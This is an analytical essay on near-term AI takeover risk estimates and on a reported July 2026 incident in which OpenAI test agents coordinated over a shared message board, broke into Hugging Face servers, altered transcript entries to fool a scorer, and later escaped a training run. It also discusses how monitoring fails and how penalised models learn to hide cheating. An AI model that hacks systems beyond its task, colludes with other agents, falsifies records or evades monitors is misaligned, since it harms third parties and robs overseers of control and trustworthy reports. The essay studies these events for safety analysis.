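Christiano (2026) warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September 2026. In a footnote he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said the numbers express his subjective beliefs and show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and he didn't claim to have a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

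The outcome he describes is close to an AI takeover, and people could survive it. He called the figures "all-things-considered", so they should account for whatever he expects developers and governments to do about the danger.

Christiano's argument begins with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that AI could do all of this research within 18 months, and he thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers would then improve the methods for training AI, which would produce more and better automated researchers. He calls the evidence on the strength of this feedback loop very uncertain, but thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Six months of this feedback could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the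 design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and Christiano argues that this could motivate an agent to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done. He thinks recent incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility. If people build a superintelligence without much more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

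He doesn't give each step its own probability, but his wording limits what they could be. If he "expects" loss of control in that situation, he must think it more than 50% likely. His 15% estimate then implies at most a 30% chance that somebody builds an inadequately aligned superintelligence within three years. The two estimates are worth separating because a reader can agree with him about the danger and disagree about the timing.

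The two figures also imply how the yearly risk changes. Humanity has a 96% chance of getting through the first year and an 85% chance of getting through all three. The chance of getting through the second and third years, given no loss of control in the first, is 0.85 ÷ 0.96, or 88.5%. If those two years are equally dangerous, the annual risk h satisfies

(1 − h)² = 0.885,

which makes h about 5.9%. A constant 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years, so Christiano seems to expect the risk to rise.

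However, this rise depends heavily on rounding. A constant risk of 5.3% a year would also add up to 15% over three years, and Christiano describes his estimates as unstable, so he would not insist on the difference between 4% and 5.3%. His argument is better evidence that he expects the annual risk to rise. If full automation of AI research might be several years away, much of the danger should come after the first year.

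Christiano describes a single dangerous transition, so constant risk is the wrong model. A constant risk of 5.9% a year would give a 99% chance of losing control over eighty years.

Christiano's estimate for the near future has risen a great deal since 2023, when his figures implied about a 3% chance of takeover by 2030. He now gives 15% for a period that ends in September 2029. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presents the statement as a change of mind by someone who had long believed that AI would advance gradually and be made safe. That seems fair about gradual progress, but he was hardly confident about safety in 2023, when he gave a 46% chance of an irreversibly damaged future.

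Christiano made the September statement as a new director of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and a member of its Safety and Security Committee. On LessWrong, one reader of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* thought he had softened the tone because he was a director, while another found it stark compared with his earlier writing. He told readers there that he owned no OpenAI shares, which is some evidence against the suspicion that he was frightening people to sell a product.

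### A coin flip if companies build AI as fast as they can

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto, in a series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. The transcript from Christiano and Wiblin opens with Christiano's claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years, which he called his most important sentence. He used "takeover" in its usual sense, to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and said that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

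He then declined to give a single number for the chance of a takeover. He had no quantitative model or reference class that could show whether a takeover was 10% or 50% likely, and he added that the answer depends on what people do. He thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly as possible and in the easiest way. He hoped the actual chance was much lower, because he didn't expect them to go as fast as they could. But he still called the risk "exceptionally high", even with realistic policy responses.

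The coin flip estimate is therefore conditional, and Christiano attached no date to it. Press reports changed both points. HeadTopics' *Paul Christiano Warns of High AI Accident Risk* applies the coin flip to the coming years "despite current policy efforts", but he gave no number for that case. Webtekno, a Turkish technology site, keeps the condition about speed but adds a three-year limit. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures, put the risk at perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions. That condition could describe the industry's present course, whereas Christiano was imagining the fastest one.

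These changes matter because his overall figure for three years, given two months earlier, was 15%. A reader of the HeadTopics summary would take it to be 50%, more than three times as high. The relationship between his two figures depends on how likely companies are to race and how dangerous a slower approach would be. Suppose there is an even chance that they build AI as fast as they can, and the risk is 10% if they don't. The overall risk would be

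0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

Christiano hasn't published the other inputs, so "exceptionally high" could mean 20% or 40%.

Christiano gave a similar estimate in 2023, when he put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. The assumptions aren't identical, since a company in a hurry may still take some precautions, but the similarity suggests that he has changed his mind much less about how dangerous careless development would be than about when the danger might arrive.

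A week after the first lecture, Christiano told Patel he sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, so the chance that it overthrows a government must be lower. Multiplying one in three by the coin flip (50%) gives about 17%, which is four times his September figure for one year.

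Several things could explain the difference between the 4% and the 17%. The 4% allows for companies slowing down, and the 17% doesn't. A superintelligence might also exist for some months before it took control. Or Christiano may have become more worried in the meantime, since he told the Toronto audience that developments over the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming. The multiplication is also crude, because the coin flip covers fast development in general, and a system that arrives within a year might be more dangerous than one that arrives later.

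The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as thinking it "quite likely" that people would lose control of their systems at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. Christiano also worries that companies couldn't safely delay a powerful system, because somebody might steal it or the methods for building it. Patel adds that he sees no single current approach to alignment with better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together could do better, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

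### Whether AI is the likeliest cause of death

Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. The most likely cause of death can account for less than half of all deaths, so his statement doesn't imply that AI will probably kill them.

Webtekno names heart disease, cancer and unintentional injuries as the commonest causes of death in the United States. Suppose the leading ordinary cause accounts for 25% of deaths, and let p be the chance that AI kills a person before anything else does. The leading ordinary cause then accounts for 25% of the remaining probability, so AI is the likeliest cause if

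p > 0.25 × (1 − p),

which means p must exceed 20%. At exactly 20%, the ordinary cause also accounts for a quarter of the remaining 80%, or 20%, and the two are tied. If the leading ordinary cause accounted for 20% of deaths, AI would need about 17%, and if it accounted for 30%, AI would need 23%. Much depends on how one groups diseases. Counting each type of cancer separately makes it easier for AI to come first.

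The calculation assumes that the danger from AI comes before people die of anything else. That is reasonable for a student in the audience but less so for an 80-year-old. If 30% of an older group die of other causes first, AI would have to kill 29% of the survivors to account for more than 20% of the group's deaths.

A 20% chance of dying because of AI also implies a considerably higher chance of takeover. In the lecture, Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he also discussed what would be lost if they didn't. If each person has a 50% chance of surviving a takeover, roughly as his 2023 figures suggest, the lifetime chance of takeover must be above 40%. If a takeover would kill four people in five, a 25% chance of takeover would be enough to give a 20% chance of death.

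His 2023 estimates would barely have supported the claim. He gave an 11% chance that most people would die because of a takeover, well short of 20%. Adding his 9% for war, terrorism and other causes brings the total to exactly 20%, but it's doubtful that a war fought with new weapons counts as an AI accident. So he has probably raised his estimate since then, unless he was speaking loosely.

His September figures are compatible with a lifetime takeover risk above 40% but don't establish it. If the risk is 15% in the first three years, the later risk, assuming no takeover by then, would have to be about 29% for the total to reach 40%. He told the audience that much of the risk is further in the future.

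The claim that AI is the most likely cause of death is much easier to support over the next three years than over a lifetime, because everyone eventually dies of something. If loss of control has a 15% chance of happening in those three years and would kill half of everyone, each person has a 7.5% chance of dying from it. If a healthy 30-year-old has a 0.5% chance of dying from all ordinary causes in the same period, AI would be by far their most likely cause of death. It would still be the most likely cause if loss of control killed only one person in ten.

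These comparisons depend on accepting Christiano's estimates or similar ones. Victoria Krakovna's estimate of a 20% chance of dying from AI before 2100 would make AI about as likely a cause of death as the leading ordinary cause. The median LEAP expert's estimate of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would make AI a much less likely cause of death than the leading ordinary one, even if such a catastrophe killed everyone.

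### Shlegeris, Lifland and Marcus

Two other safety researchers have warned about the next year. Webtekno reports that Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, sees a 20% chance that misaligned AI will make normal life impossible within a year. He suggested that people might die or be enslaved, or that side effects might include major wars and the release of biological weapons.

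Shlegeris's 20% is five times Christiano's 4% for one year, but it covers a broader outcome. It includes disasters such as a terrible war that ends normal life without permanently ending human control, which Christiano's figure leaves out. Over three years, Shlegeris's estimate for the same outcome must be at least 20%, while Christiano gives only 15% for his narrower one. Without a separate estimate of takeover from Shlegeris, it is impossible to tell how much they disagree about it.

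Eli Lifland, the forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, now works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. According to Webtekno, he wrote after looking at new research on how much AI is speeding up its own development that he was very worried humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. The statement contains no probability. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten listed him at 35%, well above Christiano's 10–20%, but that list set no time limit, so the 35% can't be used as his estimate for the coming year.

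Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author who has long criticised claims about language models, is much less worried about extinction. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian news report, says he told Business Insider that AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but that he saw no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term. IT之家's *前 OpenAI 研究员：当前活着的人最有可能死于 AI 失控* instead reports that he found no credible evidence of extinction soon. He made these remarks before the Toronto lectures, so they weren't a reply to Christiano.

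Marcus and Christiano disagree less directly than the news reports suggest. Christiano's 4% and 15% are for loss of control, and killing everyone is much harder than taking control. So Marcus could be right that extinction is not a serious near-term possibility, even if Christiano is right that a takeover is one. To answer Christiano fully, a sceptic would have to explain why AI systems won't soon be able to take control, or why people would stop them.

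Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega*, a Polish account of the first lecture, makes an objection of this kind. A future system would have to hide its intentions for long enough, predict what its overseers would do, acquire resources and use real infrastructure, all without anyone detecting it and shutting it down in time. AI would also have to keep improving quickly, which shortages of data, energy or computing power might prevent. It concludes that this list of conditions is very long and that the warning describes a possible scenario, not a prediction.

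The list is a good reason to doubt that a takeover within months is likely. It is a weaker argument against an estimate of 4%, which already leaves a 96% chance that at least one condition fails. Treating the conditions as separate obstacles would also commit Yudkowsky's multiple stage fallacy, because a system that could deceive expert overseers for months would probably be good at acquiring resources.

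A year without the outcome in question would do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose somebody thinks 4% and 20% are equally likely to be the right estimate of the chance that it happens within a year. The chance that it doesn't happen is 96% under the lower estimate and 80% under the higher one. If the year passes without it, that person should raise the probability that the lower estimate was right from 50% to 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.80), or about 55%.

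## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the warnings around it

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that works on a task on its own, using software tools. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and without internet access. Its staff had seen agents break both restrictions in May, but this early warning did not prevent the break-in.

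Most of what the public knows comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the months before the attack, the attack itself and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals almost entirely with 7 to 13 July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove confidential details. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

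### From impossible tasks to a joint attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and customers could already use a version of it. The other, which did most of the damage, was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

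Some of the test's 898 tasks seem to be impossible. OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so agents probably started looking for other ways to pass when they got stuck.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on 8 July. Some discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents, at most a few per cent of the total, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on this message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90% of them quickly took part.

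The agents also divided up the work, with one sending hundreds of assignments to others. Some recruited others to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the group useful information. METR thinks the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. According to its reading of the transcripts, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the others.

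### What the agents were looking for

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. But METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

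In fact, OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. They didn't need the break-in even to cheat. METR's explanation seems better than the earlier one because it accounts for why the agents kept going once they had answers.

The agents collected passwords and took control of servers just to get a better test score, which fits Carlsmith's point that power helps with almost any objective. Neither report found that they were seeking lasting power over anyone, so the incident illustrates only the first part of his argument.

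Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. METR found altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. The alterations were all small trials, though METR couldn't rule out larger ones it had missed. In the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. But it reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, though the two reports may describe different records. The discrepancy matters because OpenAI's plan to prevent another attack relies heavily on monitoring.

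### The damage and its discovery

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained some private data, four private code repositories and credentials for several internal services. They also used somebody's account at another online service and broke into a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to a Finnish news report, ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf later said the agents had stolen no critical data. The credentials could have given a malicious attacker access to much more, but the harm was far below the 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in the LEAP panel's question about smaller disasters.

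Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, through a security system that uses language models to sort alerts. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two days after they first got into its servers. It told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

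OpenAI discovered its link to the break-in only after an alert on 19 July about its own research systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online, and they contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

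The alert of 19 July concerned a separate break-in at OpenAI. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their test environment. The same day, agents running on another unreleased model found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

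People who know the incident well disagree about what it implies for existential risk. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe "close to zero" in November, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Exame notes that such an incident helps engineers build protections but doesn't show how often catastrophes happen.

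### Warnings from May to July

Developers already had reason to expect cheating on difficult tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, analysed 44 incidents of AI misbehaviour, about 25 of which involved deception. On tasks of eight hours or more, agents cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared successful.

OpenAI had more specific warnings of its own. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach the internet. Around that time, about 46 days before agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, an OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access, but OpenAI's report doesn't mention any response.

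On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using the service to communicate and move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. This time OpenAI acted quickly. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had administrator control. They took the service offline that day and cancelled the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, blocked the routes the agents had used, and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

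OpenAI responded to the most serious warning within a day, but its staff repaired particular security flaws without stopping the agents from looking for others. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't recognise at the time how important the agents' communication was.

Missing the warnings may also have made the attack more likely. OpenAI trained the research model while the message board and the internet access were available. Its investigators found that some agents had earned rewards in training with unauthorised methods, which encouraged that behaviour. They think this training probably made it easier for agents to think of a message board during the July test.

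Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes some early signs could, with hindsight, have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI still describes the attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint goes too far if it means that staff should have predicted the details. But by 5 July staff knew that agents could take over a service meant to contain them, and OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May.

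OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if that is true, an alert wouldn't have been enough if staff had again decided to continue the test, as they did in June. METR's investigation can't show whether staff would have acted on an alert, because it didn't cover OpenAI's response to the earlier warnings. The Decoder reports that METR has called for broader independent investigations that would also examine the training that produced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work.

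### How long developers took to find out and tell others

Other developers' agents had also broken into real systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Google confirmed a breach that had happened in May. Another incident, in June, involved a Medicare portal. The developer learned of it in August and made it public in September.

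| Incident | Happened | Developer learned | Developer told outsiders | Delay before learning | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear | 3 to 4 months |
| Messages and internet access in OpenAI's training runs | From 12 May | About 26 May | August | 2 weeks | About 3 months |
| Google's breach | May | Unclear | September | Unclear | About 4 months |
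| Medicare portal | June | August | September | About 2 months | About 3 months |
| Agents' control of OpenAI's shared service | 26 June | 5 July | August | 9 days | Up to 2 months |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20–21 July | 9 days | 9 to 10 days |
| OpenAI's stored secrets | 19 July | 19 July | August | Same day | Up to 38 days |
| Escape from an OpenAI training run | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | Minutes | Up to 5 days |

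OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, but by then Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI took longer to disclose the incidents inside its own systems. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both announced that their models had hacked real systems, which suggests that the attack prompted them to check their old tests.

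The table can include only disclosed incidents, so it probably makes developers look faster than they are. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had published only 27 of these incidents, about a third, when the state sued. A loss of control doesn't always lead to a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. But if the state's numbers are right, more than 50 incidents were still unpublished in November.

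### Pauses, a dropped pledge and a lawsuit

OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

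The companies decided for themselves when to stop and when to restart. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that promise in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still suspended certain tests and training environments in August in response to an incident, but that is a much smaller step than pausing development.

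The federal government also relied on voluntary action. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding.

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. California opened a formal investigation in September and sued on 16 November, four months after the attack. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, and seeks a court order and financial penalties. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, it also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

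OpenAI replied that California was singling it out and that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem. Incidents at other developers support the second claim, but they don't excuse OpenAI's decision to continue the test in June.

### The escape of 20 September

A similar failure happened less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent such failures. On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened.

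OpenAI's August plan aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and have them pause the work if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company was still developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody responded. Its detection had improved greatly since July, when the company took nine days to connect its agents with the attack, but stopping the September run took about twice as long as the plan allowed.

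By 25 September, OpenAI had paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to the escape, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.

OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had shown that the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This time the company acted on a warning before release. In November, it also announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to Mills's *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026). Checks tied to a release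 could still miss a system like the research model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

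## Why an ignored error may cost more in a more capable system

The break-in at Hugging Face did little lasting damage. People who call it a warning are mostly worried about what the same failure would do in a stronger system. Two weeks after the attack, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) argued that later models could put utilities, hospitals, banks and communications systems at greater risk if policymakers and defenders didn't take the warning seriously. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, had made the general point in 2025. According to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*, he feared that once people had given AI systems much more power, mistakes would be harder to prevent and alignment failures would do more harm.

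### Actions, error rate and damage

The expected loss from a system's errors is the average loss over many repetitions of the same situation. It can be written as

L = N × p × D,

where N is the number of consequential actions the system takes, p is the share that go wrong, and D is the average damage per error.

Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 consequential actions a year, gets 1% of them wrong and does $10,000 of damage each time. It makes ten errors a year, with an expected loss of $100,000. Its more capable successor takes ten times as many actions, has a tenth of the error rate and does five times as much damage per error. The successor also makes ten errors a year, but they cost $50,000 each, so the expected loss is $500,000. The change is

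10 × 0.1 × 5 = 5.

To keep the loss at $100,000, the successor's error rate would have to fall by a factor of 50, to 0.02%.

With other invented numbers, the successor's expected loss would be lower. If it took ten times as many actions, but its error rate fell to a fiftieth and the damage per error only doubled, the expected loss would drop by 60%. So the formula alone doesn't show that more capable systems are more dangerous. But a falling error rate reduces the expected loss only if it falls by a larger factor than the number of actions multiplied by the damage per error rises.

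Real error rates vary enormously with the task. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. That is about one per 47,000 runs, but a million runs at the same rate would produce 21 intrusions. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's own hacking tests, agents took forbidden actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. (The institute, AISI for short, is a government body that tests AI models.)

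The average damage per error can also be very different from the damage people usually see. If 999 of every 1,000 errors by the successor cost $1,000 each and the other one costs $49 million, the average is still about $50,000. But with ten errors a year, the chance of a $49 million error in any one year is only about 1%. In a year without one, the successor's losses would total $10,000, a tenth of the older system's, and its owner would reasonably think it much safer.

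### What raises the damage per error

The most obvious reason errors do more harm as systems become more capable is that people tend to give those systems more access, since an assistant that can't act on anything is of little use. An agent with an administrator's password can delete a company's records if it misunderstands a request, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer. 80,000 Hours notes that nobody knows what a swarm like the one in July would do to a bank or a hospital.

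More capable agents can also gain access that nobody gave them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) describes AISI's test of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the protected research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, never did. The typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

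AISI's test was easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were disabled, there were no human defenders, and one important Windows protection was off. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that helped AISI review the network, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The comparison with Sol is still informative if Sol failed with the same advantages.

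A faster agent can do more damage before anybody stops it. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's agents carried out in hours an attack that would have taken a human hacker weeks. In September, OpenAI's overseers needed two hours to end a run. If agents become ten times faster and overseers still need two hours, the agents will get ten times as much done in that time. The overseers would have to respond within 12 minutes to keep the damage constant.

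Copies of one model share its flaws. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the systems are unrelated, about one hospital has a failure each day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If the hospitals all use copies of the same flawed model, every system might work for 99 days and then fail on the hundredth. The average number of failures is the same, but no neighbouring hospital can take the patients. Nearly all the active agents METR studied joined the July attack, so whatever led one to join probably affected the others too.

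How many errors people catch matters just as much. If people catch 90% of a system's errors before they do harm, 10% get through. If the work becomes so fast or complicated that people catch only half, five times as many get through, even though the system makes no more errors than before. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports Christiano's prediction that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so they will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. Those checkers might be better than people at finding mistakes, but if they come from the same developer, they may share the flaws they are meant to find.

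### How ignoring a warning adds to the cost

The points so far also apply to new errors. Ignoring an old error makes matters worse only if the flaw that caused it persists in later systems, or if the delay makes that flaw harder to fix.

Flaws can survive from one model to the next because developers reuse training tasks, grading software and test environments, and train new models partly on the output of old ones. OpenAI's research model, for instance, had trained in an environment that rewarded some unauthorised methods. A flaw that one team could have repaired in a single model may be in several successors and dozens of products a year later, each needing its own repair.

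Some flaws may also pass between models through training data that doesn't mention them. In lecture slides, Evans describes his group's work on subliminal learning, in which a student model trains on data, such as lists of numbers, written by a teacher model. The student can pick up the teacher's preferences even though nothing in the lists mentions them, so a developer who searched the data for objectionable content would find nothing to delete. The effect appears mainly when both models started as the same model, which is common within one company.

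A hasty response to a warning can also do harm, because penalising visible misbehaviour may teach a model to hide it. Suppose agents cheat on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and monitors catch and stop 80 of the attempts. The developer penalises every attempt the monitors catch, and agents respond by giving up 65 of the 80 and finding hidden ways to carry out the other 15. Total cheating falls from 100 attempts to 35 and the alarms stop, so the developer believes the problem is solved. But all 35 remaining attempts get through, up from 20 before the penalties, so the damage rises by three-quarters.

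The introduction to Christiano and Wiblin reports something similar in existing models, which sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when penalised for cheating. How often they do so is crucial. If only five of the 80 attempts had become hidden, 25 would get through instead of 20, and better monitoring might offset the extra five.

Evans's slides describe a similar dilemma about a model's written reasoning. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model might learn to write pleasant things and conceal bad intentions. If they reward only the answers, the reasoning may drift into a dialect that people can't read. He still thinks developers should try to keep the reasoning legible, because people can currently detect bad intentions in it.

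Past some level of capability, an error may also become impossible to undo. People can switch off today's agents, restore backups and compensate victims, but they couldn't if a system were able to stop them. Imagine a technology with a 10% chance of disaster each time people use it, and suppose engineers learn enough from each disaster to halve that chance. If people survive the disasters, the technology soon becomes much safer. But if the first disaster is permanent, nobody can apply what engineers would have learned from it, and there is an 88% chance that it happens within 20 uses. Engineers can then reduce the risk only by learning from theory and milder failures, so if they ignore a mild failure, they lose one of their few opportunities to learn.

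Developers and governments may not respond to such failures even when they notice them. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that they ignored nearly all the warnings in the nine months before the summer's incidents. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its programming agent to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. The story briefly made front pages. *Ignored* may be too strong, since a company can respond without telling anyone, but OpenAI clearly ignored a warning in June when it continued its test after an alert.

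Warnings can also be hard to interpret. In his Cold Takes blog post *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky expected some warning signs before a disaster. He thought they could be confusing and ambiguous, and would come when companies had strong reasons to release powerful systems quickly. He described how disaster could follow even if companies tried to respond to several of these signs.

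### Christiano's comparison with a takeover

Christiano thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents met an obstacle, found each other, pooled their work, took access nobody had given them and tried to deceive the system that would judge them. In his view, the two main escalations missing from the attack were treating humans as obstacles to overcome and aiming to take full control.

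He expects the first of these could develop from behaviour people have already seen. In July, the scorer was keeping the agents from a good result, so they looked for ways to defeat it. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes his warning that "future agents may end up treating humans as another obstacle" and then look for ways around them. Even an agent that didn't hate people could do this, because it would only need a goal that people were likely to interrupt.

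Christiano says the incidents so far have done very little harm. But he told BetaKit in October 2026 that the harm might be irreversible if similar failures happened in very powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks. He saw a real chance that within six to 18 months, so by about April 2028, there would be systems that humanity would find very hard to defeat if they tried to escape control or fight. If he is right, a repeat of the July attack in 2028 could involve agents that people couldn't cut off the way Hugging Face did on 13 July.

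He also told Patel that methods of risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice things going wrong and respond properly. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, which supports his view, though its faster detection in September suggests that companies can improve.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the test cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The typical case back then was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass, whereas in July more than a thousand agents worked on joint projects that outlasted any one of them.

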